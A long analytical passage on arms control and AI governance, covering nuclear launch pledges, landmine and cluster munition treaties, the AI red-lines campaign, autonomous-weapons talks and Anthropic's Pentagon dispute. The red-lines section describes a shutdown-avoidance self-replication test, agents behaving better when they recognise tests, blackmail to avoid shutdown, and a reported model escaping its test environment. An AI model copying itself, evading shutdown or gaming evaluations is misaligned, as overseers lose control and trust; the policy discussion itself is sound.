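In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had that kind of knowledge. A new satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. CNAS (2022) notes that human judgement stopped some of the Cold War's most dangerous warning failures.

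Human approval does not always prevent mistakes. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time and no good way to discover the error, so they accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

A small change to the nuclear example can affect how much control the president has without affecting compliance with the Lima sentence, or affect compliance without affecting control.

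| Change | Is the Lima sentence kept? | Does a human really control the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| A radar crew that has not seen the AI's output must confirm the attack | Yes | Mostly |
| The system shows four options, all of them strikes | Yes | Partly, because the president has to think of waiting |
| The order goes out unless the president objects within six minutes | Probably not | No |
| Last year the president ordered the system to retaliate if the capital was destroyed | Disputed | Only when giving that order |
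| The president is dead, and a colonel with independent radar data decides | Yes | Yes, though few people would have chosen the colonel |

The standing order offers the clearest opportunity for relabelling, because a government could describe last year's signature as the human decision and the machine's launch as merely carrying it out. The Lima sentence does not explicitly rule this out. The 2022 statement guards against it better, since it also requires human involvement in executing the decision.

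The capability objection is also strong here. A system that prepares a launch order and waits for a person to press a key can do nearly everything that an automatic launcher can. Separate codes, physical keys and crews who must act together keep such a system from launching on its own, but none of the pledges mentions them.

### Turning the principle into rules

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, sees a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. But he describes this consensus in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as only the beginning of a more complicated problem. Saltini and Pan likewise argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that keeping a person in the decision is not enough to manage the risks.

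American and Chinese experts do not share a vocabulary for human control. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each side could see what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) finds that the Chinese side has begun to define "meaningful human control", while the Americans do not use the term. Two governments could therefore sincerely promise human control and still build quite different systems.

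Recent proposals are meant to be more specific. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of possible steps on acceptable uses. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals for a red line around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The hotline may be the most useful of these in the six-minute example, because calling the other capital is one of the few checks that do not depend on the president's own sensors.

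Governments could also make promises about procedure, such as never launching on the evidence of a single type of sensor, or not showing the AI's conclusion to the people who confirm an attack before they make their own assessment. Rivals could not fully verify that these promises were kept, but they might learn something from exercises, defectors or budgets. A state that wanted to launch as fast as possible would have to give up some speed to comply.

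Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, is fairly hopeful about such agreements. It finds that governments have disavowed autonomous launch without formally renouncing it, and that AI may be easier to discuss than other nuclear subjects. It also thinks people exaggerate the danger of rules falling behind the technology, because militaries take years to absorb a new tool. That argument is persuasive for satellites and radars, but less so for a planning assistant, which a headquarters could install on ordinary computers and start relying on within weeks.

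Traditional arms control offers little help for now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The conference would have been a natural place for all five recognised nuclear powers to adopt the 2022 promise together, which would also have answered Russia's complaint that they had not first discussed the subject among themselves.

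States without nuclear weapons have kept pressing for human control over existing arsenals. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for it at the end of a conference at the UN. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports that the nuclear powers did not attend.

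## Landmines and cluster munitions: how far stigma binds states that did not sign

The nuclear powers could ignore a conference they did not attend. Campaigners have used two treaties on conventional weapons to put similar pressure on governments that did not join, and have done so for long enough that some of the results can be measured. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 forbids most bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives, because many of these fail to go off at first and can explode later, as mines do. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty.

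Both treaties ban making, keeping and transferring the weapons as well as using them, and require members to destroy their stocks. The objection that a ban on use leaves the capability in place is therefore much weaker for these treaties than for most AI bans.

### How the bans came about

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments were then trying to tighten an older treaty on conventional weapons, but any one state could block changes, and by 1996 they had agreed only on modest limits. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban that nobody had yet negotiated. The talks were open to states that wanted a ban, and no government had a veto.

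The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean Peninsula, and left the negotiations when the other countries refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty. Refusing the exceptions preserved the kind of flat rule that Schelling thought easiest to converge on, but it left the most important military power outside the treaty.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after Israel fired large numbers of them into Lebanon in 2006. Britain at first wanted to keep two of its own types, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up both in May 2008. The political scientist Margarita Petrova traces this change in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016). Britain had accepted that cluster munitions causing unacceptable harm to civilians should be banned, and campaigners then produced evidence from Lebanon that one of the types it called reliable often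 failed to explode.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons, such as shells with fewer than ten submunitions that each seek out a single target and disable themselves if they miss. Several European armies kept shells of this kind. The exemption narrows the ban rather than letting states keep banned weapons under another name, because the exempt shells lack most of the features that made other cluster munitions dangerous to civilians.

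Negotiators defined a mine by what sets it off, so the mine treaty still covers newer designs. It allows a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier fires it but not if a tripwire does. The definition also covers a Russian mine with a sensor that detects footsteps, and mines that Ukrainian volunteers 3D-print for drones to drop.

### How the stigma is meant to reach absent states

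A government that has not joined the treaties may still want to sell weapons, borrow money, fight alongside allies and look respectable. Campaigners have used all of these interests to put pressure on such governments.

The strongest evidence that stigma binds states outside the mine ban treaty comes from exports. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual survey by the campaign ICBL-CMC, had conclusively documented no transfers of antipersonnel mines between states from 1999 until November 2024. At least nine governments outside the treaty had formally suspended exports, including China, Russia and the United States. The campaign credits the stigma, which is plausible, and the treaty may have helped to keep the trade closed. But the treaty did not close it, since the United States suspended exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty, and several other governments did so in the mid-1990s.

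Financial pressure has led some companies to stop making these weapons. Norway's state pension fund dropped Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because the company made mines, and in 2015 the company said it had left that business. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop, citing weak orders and difficulty getting political approval for exports. But a government can find another supplier. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them.

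Alliances have had mixed effects on states that did not sign. In 2002 the United States removed the mines it had stored in Norway, but the cluster convention expressly lets members fight alongside allies that use the banned weapons. American cluster munitions bound for Ukraine reportedly passed through Germany, a member of the convention.

Governments also have to justify supplying these weapons. President Biden called his July 2023 decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine very difficult. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that when he agreed to send antipersonnel mines as well, in November 2024, officials stressed that the mines would stop working after a set time, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin argued that Ukraine needed them to slow Russian attacks. Governments rarely defend sending artillery shells in this way. These justifications are good evidence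 that a stigma exists, but it did not stop the United States from sending the weapons.

UN votes are much weaker evidence. In 2024, 173 states voted for the annual resolution supporting the mine treaty, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. Singapore voted in favour but said a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

### What the numbers measure

| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
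|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 (November 2026) | 112 (late 2025) |
| Weapons that members destroyed | Over 55 million | 1.5 million, holding 178.5 million submunitions |
| Countries that stopped production | As many as 40 | 18 |
| Countries that produce or reserve the right to (2025) | 12, of which 4 seemed active | 17 |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other leftover explosives | 1,063 |

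The treaties' clearest achievement is getting members to destroy their stocks. All 41 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions that declared stocks have finished destroying them (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Some armies would have scrapped old weapons anyway, but hardly any would have scrapped all of them by a deadline.

Russia, the United States and other states outside the mine treaty did destroy mines, but the total stock held by such states is nearly useless as a measure of stigma. ICBL-CMC estimates that it fell from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million. But ICBL-CMC once put China's stock at 110 million, and in 2014 China said that it had fewer than five million. If the 1999 total included the older estimate, as seems likely, this revision accounts for up to 105 million of the estimated fall of about 110 million.

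Production is better evidence of how far stigma binds states outside the treaty. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States are among those that stopped, although they had not joined the treaty. India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea still seemed to be making or developing them in 2025.

UN News reported in September 2025 that ten countries had used cluster munitions in the 15 years since the convention took effect, none of them a member. The treaty may have restrained its members, but selection would explain this record equally well, since the states that expected to need the weapons stayed out.

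Casualty counts are the figures that campaigners quote most, and the hardest to interpret. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, and have since nearly doubled. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Myanmar had 1,891 in 2025, more than any other country, and that both sides in its civil war lay mines. Syria's total rose by more than half to 1,602, largely because people went home to mined land after the government fell. Casualties can therefore rise sharply where nobody is laying mines. They can also fall because a war has ended or deminers have cleared mines.

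The type of weapon is a better guide to current conduct. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) attributes 2,077 of the casualties in 2024 to improvised mines, which armed groups mostly make themselves. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Current use of cluster munitions is even easier to assess, because most victims are hit in the attack itself. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Of the 1,063 casualties, 927 were in Ukraine, where Russia and Ukraine both use cluster munitions and neither has joined the convention.

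### Did the treaty change American policy?

The United States is the best test of whether stigma can restrain a state that refused to sign.

| Date | American policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress suspends exports |
| 1997 | The government refuses to sign the treaty, and production ends |
| 2014 | President Obama gives up production, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | President Trump lifts those limits |
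| 2022 | President Biden restores them |
| November 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump's government lifts the limits on use again |

From 1991 until the reversal in December 2025, the only known American use of mines was of a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The simplest explanation is that the armed forces did not need mines. They fought mostly in distant countries against enemies without large armies, and mines would have hindered their own troops.

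*Entrapping Gulliver* (2020), by the political scientist Adam Bower, follows American decisions on landmines through successive administrations and weighs the treaty's influence against explanations based on military interest. If mines had just become obsolete, the Pentagon should have given them up willingly, with little mention of the treaty, whereas if the stigma mattered, presidents should have tightened the rules over military objections and compared their policies with a treaty they had rejected. Bower found that American practice came to match much of the treaty although military leaders kept defending the weapon, and he attributes a good part of this to social pressure.

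The policy texts support him. Just Security reported that in 2014 the government said it was looking for ways to join the treaty eventually. In 2022 it promised that, except in Korea, it would not "assist, encourage, or induce" others to do what the treaty prohibits, using verbs from the treaty's first article. This copied wording is good evidence of the treaty's influence, just as it was of European influence on AI laws in Texas and Kazakhstan.

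Nobody can observe what US policy would have been without the treaty, which limits Bower's study. Still, the two weapons can be roughly compared, because Biden sent both to Ukraine during the same war, cluster munitions 16 months before mines. The mine treaty was older and had far more members, so this order is what we would expect if a stronger stigma caused a longer delay. But Ukraine was desperately short of artillery shells in 2023, and cluster shells filled that gap, so military need could explain the order just as well.

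Trump's two reversals show how much the restraint depended on who was president. According to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, the memo of 2 December 2025 called mines a "force multiplier". The memo proposed lifting all geographic limits on their use and gave officials 90 days to recommend a new policy. The text published by the Department of War still mentions limiting the risk to non-combatants. *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobby group FCNL, confirms that the United States now has no ban on using antipersonnel mines. Handicap International reports that in August 2026 the State Department also told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

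### Six departures in a year

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. ICBL-CMC (2025) calls this the first time a state had left any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Lithuanian government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions and that Lithuania should not deny itself a weapon it might need for its defence.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed flexibility and freedom of choice. Finland's prime minister said there was no immediate military threat, but that leaving would let the country prepare for change in more ways. Finland, Lithuania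 and Poland indicated that they would begin producing mines after leaving.

These are serious reasons. Mines are cheap and slow down an attacker, and a small army has few ways to delay a much larger one. Finland must watch about 1,300 kilometres of border with Russia.

But three of the five armies had recently said they could manage without mines. Finland's defence forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient and modern weapons existed. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was no current need to leave the treaty, and three months later his minister recommended leaving.

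Russia had been at war with Ukraine throughout, so the war alone does not explain the timing. The ministers' statement came eight weeks after Trump returned to office, when European governments were starting to doubt American protection, and this may have mattered more than anything new about mines. The ministers also wanted to show Russia that they were ready to fight. Leaving a popular treaty makes that message more credible because it angers friendly governments.

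Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine treaty. Its border is short and lies in the Arctic, so the military case for mines was weaker. It had also hosted the negotiations on the mine treaty and led those on cluster munitions, while Finland and Poland joined the mine treaty only in 2012. Fear of Russia was apparently not enough on its own to make a committed member leave.

### Ukraine's suspension

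Ukraine is still a member of the mine treaty. It could not legally leave during the war, because a withdrawal does not take effect while a state is fighting, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that it had joined relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

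The legal argument for suspending the treaty is weak. The treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and does not provide for suspension, and several states have formally objected, as Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) reports. The moral argument is much easier to sympathise with, since Russia has used mines on a vast scale and never signed the treaty.

Ukraine still acts as though it feels the stigma. In its official report of April 2025, it insisted, partly in capital letters, that it does not produce antipersonnel mines. Meanwhile, a Ukrainian group was raising money online for components to make 10,000 of them. ICBL-CMC had seen increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines, and found in its 2026 survey that Ukraine was using them.

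### What stigma is worth when war seems likely

Suppose mines would be worth 20 points to a country if it were invaded and nothing otherwise, and that it would lose 1 point in reputation by leaving the treaty. The country should stay as long as it puts the chance of invasion below 5 percent. If its estimate rises from 2 to 10 percent, it should leave, even though the stigma has not changed.

The numbers are invented, but they help explain why two decades of good compliance in Europe were such weak evidence of what would happen in 2025. For most of that time, states gave up little by keeping the promise. The outcome is consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument.

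The reputational damage can also shrink in practice. At least 22 members of the mine treaty expressed concern about the departures, 101 Nobel laureates signed a statement, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. Yet ICBL-CMC describes the public reaction of other members as "relatively muted". The five countries are still in good standing in NATO and the EU, and no government is known to have punished them. Their allies evidently thought the fear of Russia was reasonable, and stigma has little effect when those expected to disapprove are sympathetic.

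Little in members' statements suggested that they would leave the mine treaty. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries urged every state to join without delay. Less than six months later, the Finnish government announced that it was preparing to leave. All five departing states had regularly voted for the annual UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines.

The departures have not yet turned into a general retreat. The mine treaty had 166 members in late 2025, then lost five and gained Lebanon. That matches the 162 members ABC News reports, so no sixth member had left by late November 2026. However, most members do not border Russia, and some have never faced a threat that would make mines tempting.

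### How much of this carries over to AI

Middle-sized countries could write a ban on an AI use without the United States or China, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons already take those two bans as their model. Pressure on companies could also work for AI, since a supplier of emotion recognition software has investors and foreign customers, as Textron did, and may drop a small product that embarrasses it.

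The monitoring would be much harder to copy. ICBL-CMC has no inspectors and no right to enter any state's territory. Its researchers can rely on public information because mines leave so much of it. Markings on some mines that Russia laid in Ukraine show production dates as recent as 2021. When Thailand accused Cambodia in 2025 of laying new mines on their border, Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British expert studied photographs and concluded that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. This gave outsiders a reason to doubt Cambodia's denial, though it did not settle the dispute.

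A banned AI system may leave no comparable evidence. A woman who loses her housing benefit knows that the money has stopped, but may never learn that a model scored her, let alone which data it used. Unlike a munition, software has no casing stamped with a date, and an agency can change it before anybody asks. Nobody can publish an annual count of people harmed by social scoring, which makes it difficult to interest journalists or to tell whether a ban is failing. Nudification is an exception, because it produces a picture that the victim can sometimes find.

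Disarmament is also harder to demonstrate. A government can blow up a million mines in front of foreign observers, and replacing them takes factories and money. If it deletes a model, it may have kept a copy. (Ukraine's 3D printers are making mines a little more like software in this respect.)

How far stigma binds a state may depend most on the value of what the state gives up. Kalniņš could tell Latvians that other weapons did the same job better than mines, and for years most armies outside the treaty behaved as if they agreed. Where a government has a good substitute for a banned use of AI, such as ordinary fraud checks in place of social scoring, moderate stigma may be enough. But five countries left the mine treaty when they felt threatened, and an AI system that decided battles would be far harder to give up than a mine.

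## The campaign for an international list of AI red lines

In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a worldwide list of prohibited uses of AI and prohibited behaviors by AI systems. By early December 2026 governments had produced no such list. They had discussed autonomous weapons longer than any other item on it, but had agreed only to keep working on the issue until 2028.

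### The Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, both non-profits, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's session in New York, with more than 200 signatories, and by mid-2026 it had over 300. None of the signatories could commit a government. They include 11 former heads of state and ministers, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons agency OPCW. Some, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that a list would bind. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

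The signatories ask for red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers' own plan for the year was much more modest, ending with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement in which willing ministers launched them. Either outcome was at least conceivable, but a treaty with working inspections by then was not. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the organisers' models, took more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature.

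The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. They offer ten examples, six of which concern uses of AI: nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring, passing off AI as human, abuse and manipulation of children, and superhuman persuasion of whole populations. The other four concern AI systems themselves: dangerous cyberattack tools, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can switch off.

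The organisers overstate their case when they describe some of these as already accepted by governments. UNESCO's sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance is not binding and defines neither term, and the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons does not cover the "critical command-and-control decisions" that the organisers add.

### Banned uses and banned behaviours

A red line on use restricts what people do with AI, while a red line on behaviour restricts what an AI system does, whoever instructs it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy website, explains the difference. The table adapts some of its examples.

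| Subject | Banned use | Banned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A city may not use AI to watch everyone in its streets | An AI assistant must refuse to track the neighbours, even if its owner asks |
| Impersonation | A fraudster may not have AI imitate someone's voice | A chatbot must never claim to be a person |
| Biological weapons | Nobody may use AI to make one | A model must refuse to help, however the user phrases the request |
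| Self-replication | Nobody may order a system to spread to other people's computers | A system must not copy itself without human approval |

A court can judge the city afterwards, using its contracts and cameras as evidence. Judging afterwards is much less useful for self-replication, because the developer may have intended no harm and it may be impossible to find all the copies. The essay therefore calls for developers to demonstrate before release that a system will not cross the red line, much as a nuclear plant operator must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Such a demonstration requires someone to turn the prohibition into a test.

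Suppose a company wants to show that its AI agent does not copy itself without permission. Testers put the agent in an isolated network, give it a long task, and leave it the password to a second computer and access to its own weights. They tell it that an administrator will switch off the computer it is running on at midnight. The agent passes if it carries on with the task or asks for more time, and fails if it moves its weights to the second computer and starts them there.

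Passing a test once shows little about how often an agent will fail. If it passes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. An agent with 10,000 clean runs might therefore still copy itself as many as 300 times a day if customers gave it a million similar tasks a day. This limit assumes that the customers' tasks resemble the test. They won't if a hostile user spends a week looking for an instruction that makes the agent misbehave, or if the agent recognises tests and behaves better in them.

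The essay asks whether developers of today's large language models can prove that the models will stay within a red line, and answers "probably they cannot". It concludes that developers should build AI differently, but a government with a large AI industry might conclude instead that the rule is too strict.

Self-replication is also one of the easier behaviours to define, because a tester can look for the copy. Power-seeking is harder to define, and the essay tentatively defines it as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future. An agent that installs faster mathematical software might meet that definition.

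Small differences in wording can greatly change what a red line prohibits. The Global Call's example on self-replication would prohibit systems *capable* of copying themselves without authorisation, whether or not they do so. An agent that can manage a company's servers can probably copy a large file from one to another, and the file could contain its own weights. This limit on capability might therefore outlaw many useful agents that a rule on behaviour would allow, provided they reliably refrained from unauthorised copying. The example about switching systems off, read literally, also rules out every model whose weights a company has published, because nobody can switch off all the copies. Z.ai publishes the weights of its models and signed anyway, perhaps because the examples commit nobody to anything.

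Scientists had already proposed such a list in March 2024, when Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In their statement, they opposed AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or mislead their developers about any of this. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed both that statement and the Global Call.

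Companies have come closest to putting behaviour and capability limits into practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them.

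### What governments agreed in 2026

The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but the states there did not. The next opportunity was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where the organisers wanted agreement on a set of verifiable red lines in an outcome document. The General Assembly had designed the Dialogue for exchanging views, with a closing summary by its chairs instead of a negotiated text, so it was poorly suited to settling the wording of a prohibition. The United States had also told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

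Two months after the Dialogue, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking "where is the action?" (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that the countries where companies develop AI, and those in their supply chains, should agree on red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits. A week later, he wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (UN News, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

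Türk also suggested a rough test, saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. OpenAI had already confirmed such an escape in July, in which one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An escape gives a regulator a definite event to act on, but it is a slightly unfair measure because it depends on the developer's security as well as the model. A careless developer could cross the line with a weaker model than a careful developer could.

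In November, governments and UN officials produced one declaration and two proposals. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

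On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will have to press for it. A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact would have a reach that the Paris Call lacks, but those three governments could also weaken its wording.

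None of these texts prohibits a company from releasing a model that spreads copies of itself across the internet. The Paris signatories did agree on a practical measure, since an alert about an incident is useful even if nobody has agreed what was wrong. But if a tester finds that a model can copy itself, no common standard requires the company to withhold it.

### Autonomous weapons and the two-tier proposal

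Diplomats have done the most detailed work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed them since 2014. The CCW's members failed to agree on a landmine ban in the 1990s, and any of its 128 members can still block a decision.

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, a ban on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed such rules in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. States would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale, and a person would have to be able to step in and deactivate them.

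| Weapon | Treatment under the ICRC's version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while the crew watches | Allowed within limits | It attacks objects, briefly and in a small area |
| A drone that searches a whole province for tanks for a day | Allowed only with a much smaller area and shorter time | Nobody can foresee who will be near a tank by then |
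| A drone that recognises soldiers and attacks them | Banned | It targets people |
| A weapon that keeps learning after launch and changes what it attacks | Banned | Its users cannot predict its effects |
| A drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has chosen | Hardly affected | A person chose the target |

Oddly, the boundary allows a machine to attack soldiers inside a tank but not those walking beside it. The last drone in the table also illustrates the capability objection. It can already recognise a vehicle and fly into it, so its owner may need only a software update to let it choose the vehicle too, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside.

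Two tiers also let a government support a ban without giving up weapons it wants. China has proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, and if the ban applies only to weapons that have all five, adding an off switch is enough to make a weapon acceptable.

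In 2023, CCW members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument by consensus. The Dutch chair has led work on a "rolling text" since 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states in favor of negotiating on that basis grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

The General Assembly's votes can overstate support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 6 November 2025 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) notes that the resolution refers to the two-tier approach and asks CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution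 did not call for negotiations to start at once, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots, so a state could vote for it without supporting a treaty.

The share of participating states voting in favour barely changed, at about 93 percent in 2023, 91 percent in 2024 and 92 percent in 2025. The comparable resolutions received 164 yes votes in 2023 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 161 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The number was lower in 2025, when eight fewer states took part, but rose to 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The more important change was the objection of the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions.

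### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The 2026 review conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the obvious moment to begin negotiations. Guterres had set a 2026 deadline, and in a video message he asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). In October, fifty states had asked for a strict mandate. Their plan included 25 days of talks in 2027, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls under the existing laws of war, and Britain did not back the fifty states.

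Delegates spent the last night of the conference debating individual words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the majority began with a binding protocol, moved to an instrument with a "presumption" that it would become a protocol, and then accepted a mixture of binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

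Løvold writes for an organisation that wants a treaty, and much of what Løvold describes happened in private. However, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of obstruction.

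The change of verb probably matters less than campaigners suggest, because Russia could have vetoed a finished treaty under either wording. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious. Those words named the two tiers, and without them the experts could fulfil their mandate by spending two years writing a guide to existing law.

Supporters could now leave the CCW and write a treaty without the main military powers, as happened with the landmine and cluster munition bans. If they do, there is a case for moving soon, because an army gives up a weapon more easily before it depends on it. ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president returned to the Security Council and argued that no weapon should put fighting beyond human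 control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*).

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

Companies can also prohibit uses of their own products. Anthropic did not want the US military to use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Department of War, which had a $200 million contract with the company, insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

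Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without people, and that they would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

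The government replied that it had no plans to do either thing, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. The last point is somewhat persuasive, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the first two did not settle the disagreement over surveillance, because an official could analyse purchased data about millions of people, consider it lawful, and not call it mass surveillance.

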